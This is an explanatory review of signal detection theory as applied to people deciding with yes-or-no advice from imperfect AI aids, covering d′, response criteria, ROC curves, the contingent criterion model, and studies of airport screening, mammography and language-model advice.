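# Signal detection analysis of human decisions made with unreliable AI advice

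## Discrimination, response criterion and the aided decision

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions between two possibilities on uncertain evidence. It separately measures how well a decision maker tells the two kinds of case apart and how much evidence they require before answering yes, which an ordinary score combines. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, date the theory to the 1940s. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list later applications including recognition memory, lie detection, jury verdicts, industrial inspection and medical diagnosis. It also suits decisions that people make with advice from a fallible artificial intelligence (AI) system, because it measures the person, the system and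 the two together on the same scale.

A security screener at a subway entrance looks at an X-ray image of a bag while a computer displays either "Danger" or "Safe". The screener may accept or reject this advice and makes the final decision. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, built a laboratory version of this task with simulated advice, which is common in this research because it lets the experimenter control how good the advice is. The term "aid" refers to the source of the advice, whether a working AI or a simulation.

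A bag with a forbidden item is a signal case and a harmless bag is a noise case. A yes to a signal case is a hit and a no is a miss; a yes to a noise case is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection. Zhou's best aid had these expected counts for every 100 bags:

| | Aid displays "Danger" | Aid displays "Safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden item present | 27 hits | 3 misses | 30 |
| No forbidden item | 7 false alarms | 63 correct rejections | 70 |

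The hit rate is the share of signal cases the person answers yes to, here 27 of 30, or 0.90. The false alarm rate is the share of noise cases the person answers yes to, here 7 of 70, or 0.10. The remaining signal cases are misses and the remaining noise cases are correct rejections, so the two rates describe performance completely.

### Evidence, d′ and c

In signal detection theory, each case gives the decision maker some amount of evidence on a single scale, such as how suspicious a bag looks. Harmless bags (noise) vary in how suspicious they look, and so do dangerous ones (signal), so each group forms a distribution of evidence. The signal distribution has a higher average but overlaps the noise distribution. The decision maker picks a cut-off, called the response criterion, and answers yes to any case whose evidence exceeds it. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms.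 Raising the hit rate while reducing false alarms requires less overlap between the distributions.

The uncertainty need not come from the senses. O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, give the example of judging a person's sex from their height. Anyone can read "5 feet 6 inches" without error and still not know whether the person is a man or a woman.

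In the standard version of the theory both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between their means in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion lies. A d′ of 0 means that the decision maker cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. The response criterion, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the two means:

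c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A negative c means that a person is inclined to say yes, and a positive c means that they are reluctant to. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), Bartlett and McCarley print this second formula with a minus sign between the two z scores. This is an error, because it would make c just −½d′.

For Zhou's aid, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. Stanislaw and Todorov work through a less balanced case, with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false alarm rate of 0.3085. The z scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

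An older measure of the criterion, β, is a likelihood ratio, calculated by dividing the height of the signal distribution at the cut-off by the height of the noise distribution there. In the same example β is 0.1295 / 0.3521, or 0.37, so this observer will say yes to evidence that is up to 2.7 times more likely under noise than under a signal. The two measures are related by ln β = c × d′. Many researchers now prefer c because, unlike β, it does not change when d′ changes.

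*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, published in January 2025, compares human inspectors with a contraband detection model on 33,819 X-ray images. The inspectors rejected 7,787 of the 8,627 images that should have been rejected and 1,224 of the 25,192 that should not. The model correctly rejected 8,288 and wrongly rejected 4,952. Its hit rate was higher, at 96% against 90%, because its criterion was lower, at −0.45 against 0.18. The inspectors discriminated better, with a d′ of 2.96 against 2.61, which a comparison of hit rates alone would not show. Both d′ values are somewhat too high, because the counts omit contraband that the inspectors and the model both missed.

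The value of z is infinite for a rate of exactly 0 or 1, which small samples often produce. A common remedy is to add 0.5 each to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the counts of signal and noise cases, before computing the rates. A hit rate of 20 out of 20 then becomes 20.5 out of 21.

### ROC curves and the equal-variance assumption

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every criterion. Each value of d′ has its own curve. A decision maker who becomes more willing to say yes moves up and to the right along the same curve, while one who gets better at telling the cases apart moves to a higher curve. The diagonal, where the two rates are equal, represents chance performance.

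Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners with simulated explosives detectors. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for security screening, gives the three detectors' hit and false alarm rates. The other columns are calculated from these rates. The last two show the share of bags each detector classifies correctly when 2% or 50% of all bags contain explosives.

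| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct at 2% | Correct at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | 86% | 20% | 1.92 | −0.12 | 80% | 83% |
| Low false alarm rate | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 94% | 78% |
| Risk-based | 21% | 5% | 0.84 | 1.23 | 94% | 58% |

The state-of-the-art detector and the one with few false alarms lie on nearly the same ROC curve but use different criteria. The risk-based detector lies on a much lower curve. It represents the state-of-the-art machine switched on for only a quarter of the bags, so it cannot discriminate well over the whole stream.

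All of these values of d′ depend on the assumption that the signal and noise distributions have equal variance, which is false in baggage screening. Testing the assumption takes more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. It requires several points on the ROC curve, which researchers get from confidence ratings or by inducing people to change their criterion. When both axes are z scores, the curve should be a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution, so equal variances give a slope of 1.

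Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional screeners to work normally in some blocks of images and, in others, to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 screeners whose behaviour changed, the hit rate for familiar items rose from 0.79 to 0.90 and the false alarm rate from 0.09 to 0.25. The stricter instruction should have changed only the criterion, but d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for unfamiliar ones. A real loss of discrimination is unlikely, since the screeners took longer over each image under the stricter instruction and looked at the forbidden items about as often. A likelier explanation is that d′ assumes a zROC slope of 1, whereas a second experiment with 122 usable participants put the slope at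 0.54 on average. Some forbidden items are much harder to spot than others, which probably widens the signal distribution.

The usual repair is a measure that takes the slope s into account:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

With s at 0.6, dₐ for familiar items was 2.03 under the normal instruction and 2.08 under the stricter one, a difference well within what chance could produce. If an AI aid only made these screeners readier to say yes, a standard analysis would make it appear to have harmed their discrimination. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting dₐ with a slope of 0.5 alongside d′ when no ROC curve is available, though they caution that the slope may differ between tasks and probably approaches 1 when discrimination is poor.

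### Where the criterion should lie

No criterion is correct in itself. The best one depends on how common signals are and on what each kind of error costs. If p is the proportion of signal cases, the optimal likelihood ratio is

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [(cost of a false alarm − cost of a correct rejection) / (cost of a miss − cost of a hit)]

If half the cases are signals, correct answers carry no penalty and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, then β* is 0.5, and the best c for someone with a d′ of 1 is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The best c rises when signals are rare. With signals in 10% of cases, both errors equally bad and a d′ of 2, β* is 9 and the best c is 1.10. The ideal decision maker then catches only 46% of signals but is right in 93% of all cases, compared with 84% at a neutral criterion.

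That result looks perverse at an airport because a miss there costs so much more than a false alarm. If explosives appear in 2% of images, a neutral criterion is optimal only when a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, and missing a bomb on an aircraft presumably costs far more. Screeners still become more inclined to answer "no" when threats are rare, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes the drop in detection to this shift. Many airports insert pictures of fictional threats into the images of real bags, partly to make targets less rare. People do adjust their criterion to frequencies and costs in the direction the formula requires, but Meyer and Kuchar cite many experiments in which the adjustment was too small.

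### The aid as a second detector

An aid can be analysed in the same way as a person. It has its own evidence, a d′ that reflects the quality of that evidence, and a criterion that its designer chooses. Makers of alarms usually choose a low criterion because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm.

Product descriptions and many experiments instead give only the aid's reliability, the share of cases on which its advice is correct. Reliability does not determine d′ or the criterion. Zhou's aid was correct in 90% of cases, with a d′ of 2.56 and a neutral criterion. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) gave screeners a simulated explosives detector that was correct on 91% of images. Its hit rate was 75% and its false alarm rate 7%, so its d′ was only about 2.15 and its c about 0.40. Because bombs appeared in 12%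 of the images, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been correct on 88% of them.

Reliability can even rank aids in the wrong order. With explosives in 2% of bags, about the upper end of what CASRA reports for checkpoints once tests and fictional threats are counted, the feeble risk-based detector in the table above is right far more often than the state-of-the-art one. With explosives in half the bags the order reverses. Neither machine has changed. Hügli and colleagues concluded that d′ and the positive predictive value, the probability that an alarm is true, describe an aid better than accuracy alone. (Some of this literature uses "reliability" to mean d′, so it is worth checking which is meant.)

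In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate and "specificity" means one minus the false alarm rate, whereas psychologists often use "sensitivity" for d′. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, an AI had a medical sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 63.9%, compared with 80.6% and 93.2% for a radiologist. These rates give a d′ of 2.22 for the AI and 2.35 for the radiologist. Despite its higher medical sensitivity, the AI was slightly worse at telling abnormal findings from normal ones, and it classified findings as abnormal much more readily.

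### Person, aid and team

An aided decision involves three values of d′: the person's when working alone, the aid's, and the team discrimination, which is computed from the person's final answers with the advice in view. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* provides the counts for all three, from 758 mammography examinations, half of which showed cancer.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
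|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 84% | 33% | 1.42 | −0.28 |
| Radiologists with AI | 78% | 15% | 1.80 | 0.13 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

The team did better than the radiologists alone and worse than the AI alone. A team can fall short of its better member through disuse, which is giving the aid's advice less weight than its quality warrants, or misuse, which is giving it more. Meyer and Kuchar show that disuse of a strong aid makes the pair perform worse than the aid would alone, and that misuse of a weak one can leave people worse off than if they had never had it. The mammography figures look like disuse. But a higher d′ is useful only with a criterion that suits the consequences of misses and false alarms. Radiologists who simply copied the AI would have missed 118 of the 379 cancers, where the team missed 84, because the AI's criterion was so much stricter.

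A person can be right to overrule an aid, so overruling alone does not show disuse. In the experiment by Hügli and colleagues, screeners ignored about half of the state-of-the-art detector's true alarms on explosives that were hard to recognise. But about 70% of that detector's alarms were false, and the screeners correctly overruled most of those. The weight an alarm deserves depends on both the person's discrimination and the aid's. The standard for judging how people use an aid is optimal combination, the weighting of both sources that gives the highest possible team discrimination.

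When performance changes after an aid arrives, either discrimination or the criterion may have changed, and the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The cause is usually a change of criterion, so measures to restore discrimination would fail. In the mammography study, the hit rate fell from 84% to 78% with AI, which on its own suggests harm. But false alarms fell more, so d′ rose by 0.38 while the criterion became stricter. Part of that gain may be an artefact of the equal-variance assumption. If mammograms had the slope of 0.6 found for baggage, the gain would shrink to about 0.17.

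A rise in team discrimination does not mean that the radiologists read the images better, because the final answers contain the AI's information as well as their own. In the contingent criterion model, for instance, a person draws the same evidence from the image as before, but needs less of it to answer yes after a yes from the aid than after a no. This alone can raise team discrimination. Team discrimination can also rise while the person's own reading of the image gets worse, if the advice more than makes up for the loss.

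## How a yes-or-no recommendation moves the response criterion

An aid's "Danger" message does not change the X-ray image, but it means the bag is more likely to hold a forbidden item. Zhou's best aid displayed "Danger" for 34 of every 100 bags, and 27 of those 34 (79%) held a forbidden item. Of the 66 bags it marked "Safe", 3 (5%) held one. The best criterion depends on how common signals are, so a screener should demand less evidence after "Danger" than after "Safe".

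Robinson and Sorkin built the contingent criterion model on this idea in 1985. Bartlett and McCarley describe the model as the most common account of how people use yes-or-no advice. It grew out of research on alarms in cockpits, factories and power-plant control rooms. In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods treated an alarm and the person who responds to it as one detection system. They showed that the setting designers usually choose, which gives the alarm itself the best hit and false alarm rates, is not the best one for the combined system.

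### The model step by step

The aid answers first, and the person then judges the case on their own evidence, using one criterion after a yes and another after a no. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), shows how to calculate d’ for someone who places both criteria ideally.

In this example, a person with a d′ of 1.5 uses an aid that has a d′ of 2.0 and a neutral criterion. The aid therefore has a hit rate of 0.841 and a false alarm rate of 0.159. Half of all cases are signals, and misses and false alarms are equally bad.

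The calculation starts with the chance of a signal given the advice. If s is the share of signals among all cases, Bayes' theorem gives

p after a yes = (aid's hit rate × s) / [aid's hit rate × s + aid's false alarm rate × (1 − s)]

For a no, each of the aid's rates becomes one minus that rate. Here p is 0.84 after a yes and 0.16 after a no. The best likelihood ratio is

β = (1 − p) / p

which is 0.19 after a yes and 5.3 after a no. So after a yes from the aid, the person should also answer yes unless the evidence is more than 5.3 times as likely under noise as under a signal. (If the two errors differ in cost, β is multiplied by the same cost ratio as in an unaided decision.) Dividing by the person's d′ turns this into a position on the evidence scale:

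c = ln β / d′

The best criterion is −1.11 after a yes and 1.11 after a no.

The team's hit rate is a mixture. The person meets some signals with the low criterion, because the aid caught them, and the rest with the high criterion, because the aid missed them. The same goes for false alarms. If H and F are the aid's hit and false alarm rates, d′ is the person's own, and Φ reverses z by turning a point on the standard normal curve into the proportion below it, then

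team hit rate = H × Φ(d′/2 − c after yes) + (1 − H) × Φ(d′/2 − c after no)

team false alarm rate = F × Φ(−d′/2 − c after yes) + (1 − F) × Φ(−d′/2 − c after no)

(Bartlett and McCarley's printed version of the second formula has a slip: one of its weights uses the person's false alarm rate where it should use the aid's.)

In the example, the person answers yes to 97% of the signals the aid caught and 36% of those it missed. The team's hit rate is 0.841 × 0.969 + 0.159 × 0.359 = 0.872, and its false alarm rate is 0.128. The team's d′ is therefore 2.27, higher than the person's 1.5 or the aid's 2.0. Yet the person's own d′ is still 1.5, both in cases where the aid answered yes and in cases where it answered no.

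The ideal gap between the two criteria, measured in ln β, depends only on the aid's hit and false alarm rates. Costs and the frequency of signals shift both criteria by the same amount. If only 10% of cases were signals, the best criterion for this person would be 1.46 without advice, 0.35 after a yes and 2.58 after a no. The gap is the same as before, but the person should now be slightly reluctant to say yes even when the aid does, because the chance of a signal is then only 37%.

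On the evidence scale, the gap also depends on the person's sensitivity. Someone with a d′ of 0.75 should move their criterion twice as far as someone with a d′ of 1.5, because their own evidence is less informative and the advice should count for more.

The two shifts can differ in size. Meyer and Kuchar consider a case where the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, the aid has a fairly low criterion of −0.3, and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The person's best criterion is −0.69 without advice, −1.32 after an alarm and 0.31 after no alarm. Silence should shift the criterion more than an alarm does, because an aid with a low criterion gives many false alarms but is seldom silent when there is a signal.

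### Shifts of the wrong size

Few people could do this arithmetic in their heads, so it matters how much an error worsens their decisions. The table below uses the same person and aid as before, and half of the cases are signals. The last column shows the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the aid's.

| Size of shift | c after a yes / after a no | Team hit rate | Team false alarm rate | Team d′ | Agreement with aid |
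|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 77% | 23% | 1.50 | 69% |
| A quarter of the best | −0.28 / 0.28 | 82% | 18% | 1.84 | 76% |
| Half of the best | −0.56 / 0.56 | 85% | 15% | 2.09 | 83% |
| Best | −1.11 / 1.11 | 87% | 13% | 2.27 | 92% |
| Twice the best | −2.22 / 2.22 | 85% | 15% | 2.08 | 99% |
| Aid alone | | 84% | 16% | 2.00 | |

A person who shifts the criterion by half the best amount loses some of the benefit but is still more accurate than the aid alone. The break-even point for this pair is about 40% of the best shift, so a person who makes only a quarter of it is less accurate than the aid alone. A shift that small would be ideal if the aid were right in 60% of cases, but this aid is right in 84%.

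The ideal user ends up agreeing with the aid 92% of the time, despite having useful evidence of their own, so high agreement alone is not a sign of misuse. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a measure of how much the person contributes to the outcome, which is the share of the uncertainty about the person's answers that remains once the aid's output is known. It is 1 if the answers are independent of the advice and 0 if the person always copies it. In the example, it is 0.41 with the best shifts and 0.66 with half-size shifts, so the person who underuses the aid has more influence on the decisions but makes worse ones.

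With a weak aid, the danger is shifting the criterion too far. Suppose a person has a d′ of 2.0 and the aid has a d′ of 0.5, so that it is right in 60% of cases. The best criteria are −0.20 and 0.20, which raise team discrimination only to 2.04. Shifting twice as far eliminates this gain. Shifting five times as far, to −1.00 and 1.00, would be right for an aid that was correct in 88% of cases, but here it lowers team discrimination to 1.58.

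In this last case, the aid does not change how well the person can tell signal from noise. After a yes from the aid, they catch 98% of signals but also answer yes to half of the noise cases, and after a no, they miss half of the signals but answer yes to only 2% of the noise cases. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of 2.0. The loss appears only when the cases are pooled, because the person becomes lenient or strict based on advice that is barely better than chance.

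Meyer and Kuchar measure underreaction and overreaction on a single scale by dividing the actual gap between the person's two criteria, measured in ln β, by the best gap. A ratio of 1 is ideal. As the ratio falls towards 0, the team performs more like the person alone, and as it rises, the team performs more like the aid alone. Whether underreaction or overreaction is dangerous therefore depends on whether the person or the aid is better. Overreacting to a better aid can waste the person's evidence but cannot make the team much worse than the aid alone, as the "twice the best" row shows. Underreacting to a worse aid does similarly little harm. In the weak-aid example, ignoring the advice altogether lowers performance by 0.04.

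### How much there is to gain

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated the highest team discrimination that ideal shifts could produce for many pairs of d′ values, adjusting the aid's own criterion each time to suit the pair. They then fitted a formula to the results, where d′H belongs to the human and d′A to the aid:

team d′ ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A)

The last term represents the loss from the aid giving only a yes or a no. If the aid shared all its evidence, the person could reach a sensitivity equal to the square root of the sum of the first two terms, which is 2.5 for a person at 1.5 and an aid at 2.0. For the same pair, the approximation gives 2.31, close to the 2.27 in the table.

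The gains are largest when the person and the aid are about equally good. If both have a d′ of 1, they can reach about 1.3 together. If the person has a d′ of 1, the best combined result is 1.08 with an aid whose d′ is 0.5, and 2.06 with one whose d′ is 2. Pairing a person with a much better or much worse aid therefore offers little benefit and could do considerable harm.

The approximation fits the calculated values closely, with a correlation of 0.998, but it fails when the two members are very unequal. For the person with a d′ of 2.0 and the aid with a d′ of 0.5, it gives a combined d′ of 1.99, which would mean that ideal use of the advice made the person slightly worse. The full calculation gives 2.04. The approximation fails in this way whenever one member's d′ is less than 0.3 times the other's.

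These results rest on several assumptions. Decisions are yes or no, and cases are independent over time. The person gains and loses by the same outcomes as the organisation, and the value of those outcomes does not depend on what the aid advised. The evidence distributions are normal with equal variance, and an alert does not change them. The person's information is uncorrelated with the aid's among signal cases and among noise cases, considered separately.

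Several of these assumptions are doubtful in practice. A screener who overrules a true alarm may well get more blame than one who misses a bomb that the machine also missed. It is then sensible for the screener to shift the criterion further after an alarm, even though this lowers team discrimination. The assumption that an alert does not change the evidence may also fail. Meyer and Kuchar cite a 1995 experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto that found some signs that people were on a different ROC curve when an alert was present, perhaps because they looked more carefully.

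The assumption of uncorrelated information probably inflates the expected benefit the most. A cluttered bag is likely to confuse both the screener and the algorithm, and an aid that errs on the same cases as the person helps less. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this by giving a person and an alarm information that was independent, partly shared or fully dependent, while the person also did a tracking task. Team discrimination fell as the overlap grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the high-overlap conditions were more realistic.

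### How far people actually shift

People tend to adjust the criterion too little to frequencies and costs, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, describes this as a robust finding. If people treat advice like other information about how likely a signal is, they should also shift the criterion too little in response to an aid.

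The early experiments largely support this. In a 1974 study by Ingleby, which Meyer and Kuchar summarise, people listened for a faint sound while a visual cue indicated whether one was likely. They changed their criterion with the cue, but clearly by less than they should have, except when the cue was highly valid. They then seemed to pay less attention to the sound and rely on the cue, although the sound alone was still the better source. In a 1977 study by Murrell, people looked for a slightly longer line among 16 lines in four groups. They too shifted their criterion less than the cue warranted, and the cue helped them only when it pointed to a particular group.

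Bartlett and McCarley list three later studies with the same pattern, including one by Elvers and Elrif and one on systems that help soldiers tell friend from foe. In a 2013 experiment, Botzer, Meyer and Parmet tested whether effort mattered. Participants judged whether items on a screen were faulty from patterns of light and dark, and the experimenters made the task harder by lowering the contrast. Participants again responded too weakly to the cues, and lowering the contrast did not change how strongly they responded.

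Practice does not always bring people to the best criterion. In *Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms*, Meyer and Ballas (1997) gave participants 500 trials in which they read a gauge to decide whether a system was malfunctioning. Some also had an alarm with the same d′ as their own, set to sound either readily or only on strong evidence. The groups behaved differently within the first 100 trials. After that, they moved towards the best criterion slowly, and in some conditions not at all.

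One possible reason is that people do not know the chance of a signal given the advice. Product specifications usually give hit and false alarm rates, which people must convert to p using Bayes' theorem. Botzer and colleagues tested this indirectly by having participants set the criterion of an aid that was their only source of information in a quality control task. One group saw the aid's hit and false alarm rates, another saw the probability of a fault after each cue, and a third saw neither. All three groups chose poor settings, but the group that saw the probabilities came closest to the best ones. Difficulty with the conversion therefore explains only part of the error.

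The evidence on worthless aids is more mixed. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that people give too little weight to valid aids and too much to invalid ones. Their main support is Meyer (2001), *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students controlled a simulated production line with the help of a red or green light. The students adjusted partly to how good the light was, but when it was unrelated to the state of the system, they kept responding to it throughout the experiment. Sluggish criterion shifts alone cannot explain this, since the best response to a worthless aid is no shift at all. The result would make sense if people treated good and bad aids as more alike than they are. Even a modest response to random advice lowers performance. A person with a d′ of 1.5 who shifts their criterion by 0.5 one way or the other, depending on the advice, drops to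 an effective d′ of 1.33.

In Maltz and Meyer's *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), participants saw a red or green cue and then, very briefly, a number showing a temperature, and decided whether to halt production. They tended to ignore both worthless and weak cues and relied only on highly valid ones. Meyer and Kuchar's later summary groups this study with Meyer's as showing that people keep responding to invalid warnings, which does not fit this result well. The two studies' results may differ because Meyer found a worthless warning hardest to ignore when it was built into the display that people had to judge, whereas Maltz and Meyer presented the cue separately beforehand. Their cues did, however, change how willing people were to take risks in general.

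Meyer's study also suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts, compliance (acting when the warning appears) and reliance (holding back when it does not). In the contingent criterion model, compliance corresponds to the criterion shift after a yes and reliance to the shift after a no, and the two shifts can be wrong by different amounts.

Later work confirms that people shift too little when an aid is at all useful. *Leaving money on the table* compared 127 people with the ideal user of the model. They always fell short, especially when the aid was most reliable or the task hardest. The formula ln β / d′ gives the largest shifts in those conditions, because a reliable aid makes ln β large and a hard task makes the person's d′ small. Douer and Meyer similarly found that people with poor discrimination relied too little on an aid much better than themselves. Outside aided decisions,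 *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, from April 2026, found criteria that were less extreme than the best ones in all five of its conditions, which had about 200 people each and included changes in both expectations and rewards.

Meyer and Kuchar infer that people in the early experiments did worse than a valid aid would have done alone, but this does not follow just from their shifting the criterion too little. In the table, a person who makes only half the ideal shift still outperforms the aid. For the person to do worse, the shift would have to be much smaller or the aid far better than the person.

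Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that makes a person tend to agree with the aid will produce shifts in the right direction, so such shifts do not prove that people use two criteria. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) got the best fit from a model in which people sometimes shift their criterion and sometimes defer to the aid.

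### Advice from a language model

Most of this evidence comes from studies using lights and simulated alarms. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, instead used advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and selected it so that 70% was correct. The 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some got no help, some got a yes-or-no recommendation with or without extra material, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

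Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 on their own, by 0.34 with an explanation, and by 0.21 with tools for exploring alternatives. The tools alone had no significant effect. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion. Benk and Miller found no significant difference between the groups in d′ or overall accuracy, and call the change in criterion a hidden bias because comparing accuracy would not reveal it.

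The d′ finding is weak evidence that the advice did not help. Each participant made only ten judgments in training and ten in the test, too few to measure an individual's d′ with any precision. The contingent criterion model predicts that even modest criterion shifts in response to advice that is 70% correct will raise team discrimination.

Some of the apparent bias towards yes in the lower criterion could also come from people who responded equally to yes and no advice, because Benk and Miller calculated a single c across all the advice each person received. The unaided participants were already reluctant to answer yes, with a baseline c of 1.16 in the statistical model. Suppose someone with that criterion and a d′ of 1 lowers it by 0.5 after yes advice and raises it by 0.5 after no advice, and the advice is right 70% of the time for signals and noise alike. Their pooled c falls to 1.04,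 because they would give few yes answers without advice, so yes advice adds more of them than no advice can remove.

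## Telling lost discrimination from a shifted criterion in the data

An experiment with a yes-or-no aid yields eight counts for each participant: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections after a yes from the aid, and the same four after a no. Several common ways of combining these counts make a shifted criterion look like a change in discrimination. Benk and Miller's single c, which combined responses to yes and no advice, was a mild example of this problem.

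Someone with a d′ of 1.5 might lower their criterion to −0.5 when the AI's advice is yes and raise it to 0.5 when the advice is no. They would then answer yes to 89% of signals and 40% of noise cases when the advice is yes, and to 60% of signals and 11% of noise cases when it is no. Each pair of rates gives a d′ of 1.5.

### Sorting trials by whether the advice was right

Researchers often compare the trials on which the aid was right with those on which it was wrong. When the advice was right, every signal came with a yes and every noise case with a no. The hit rate of 89% on these trials therefore comes from the lenient criterion and the false alarm rate of 11% from the strict one, which gives a d′ of 2.5. On the trials with wrong advice, the hit rate is 60% and the false alarm rate 40%, for a d′ of 0.5. The comparison makes it look as if right advice improved this person's discrimination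 and wrong advice greatly reduced it.

The error follows directly from the definitions of d′ and c:

apparent d′ when the advice is right = d′ + (c after no − c after yes)

apparent d′ when the advice is wrong = d′ − (c after no − c after yes)

The gap in apparent d′ between right and wrong advice grows with the size of the criterion shift, so people who use an aid well can look very poor at discriminating when it is wrong. The ideal user described earlier, with a d′ of 1.5 and criteria of −1.11 and 1.11, would have an apparent d′ of 3.72 with right advice and −0.72 with wrong advice, answering 97% and 36% of cases correctly. Performance below chance when the aid is wrong therefore does not prove misuse.

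The mistake is easy to correct if a study reports the hit and false alarm rates. Both ways of sorting use the same four z scores but pair them differently, so the average of 2.5 and 0.5 is the true value, 1.5. Half their difference, 1.0, is the gap between the two criteria.

Vision research offers a close parallel, because a scene can make people expect an object much as a yes from an aid makes them expect a signal. Psychologists had found that people detect objects better in scenes where they belong, and took this as evidence that knowledge of a scene helps people see. *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* (1998) replicated the advantage with the original method, but the advantage disappeared in two experiments that controlled for response bias and in another that removed the bias by making people choose between alternatives.

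The same caution applies to comparisons of valid with invalid cues, such as those in Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. Sorting by whether the advice was correct is right only when the question is whether people can tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) addresses that question, counting following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm.

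*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether pairs of aircraft would pass too close to each other, with and without an aid that was right 90% of the time. Accuracy was 94% when the aid was right and 73% when it was wrong, against 89% on matched trials without it. If the criteria were symmetrical, these figures correspond to d′ values of about 3.1, 1.2 and 2.5. The first two average about 2.2, so a criterion shift of just under 0.5 in each direction accounts for most of the difference between them. The remaining shortfall of about 0.3 from the value without the aid could be a real loss of discrimination, or it could come from averaging over people or from people occasionally following the aid blindly.

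### Pooling all aided trials

A simpler analysis computes one d′ from all the aided trials and compares it with the d′ from unaided trials. The aided d′ measures team discrimination, which combines the person's own d′ with the aid's information and two criteria, as the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* show.

The person who shifts by 0.5 has the same discrimination whatever the aid's reliability, but their pooled d′ would be 1.33 with an aid that guesses, 2.05 with one that is right 84% of the time and 2.29 with one that is right 93% of the time. At a reliability of 59%, the shift helps as much as it hurts, and the pooled d′ is 1.5, the same as without the aid. These figures assume an aid with a neutral criterion and equal numbers of signal and noise cases.

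In three experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether images of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Pooled d′ was 0.54 higher with the aid than without it. But every model Bartlett and McCarley fitted to the answers assumed that the participants' own d′ stayed the same.

Pooling different people's counts causes a similar error. If two people both have a d′ of 1.5, but one has a criterion of −0.5 and the other 0.5, their combined counts give a d′ of 1.33. Sperling and Dosher (1986) discuss such mixtures in a chapter on people's strategies in perceptual tasks.

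### What else can look like a criterion shift

Splitting the trials by the aid's advice avoids both errors. It does not show why the criterion c is lower after "yes" advice than after "no" advice, because any tendency to agree with the aid has that effect.

The main rival account is blind following. On some trials the person gives the aid's answer, and on the rest they judge without it. The table compares the person who shifts their criterion by 0.5 with one who follows blindly on 40% of trials and otherwise judges with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion. The aid has a d′ of 2.0.

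| | Shifts criterion by 0.5 | Follows blindly on 40% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hit and false alarm rates after a yes | 89%, 40% | 86%, 54% |
| Hit and false alarm rates after a no | 60%, 11% | 46%, 14% |
| c after a yes and after a no | −0.50, 0.50 | −0.59, 0.59 |
| d′ after either kind of advice | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| d′ when advice is right and when it is wrong | 2.50, 0.50 | 2.20, −0.18 |
| d′ with all aided trials pooled | 2.05 | 1.69 |

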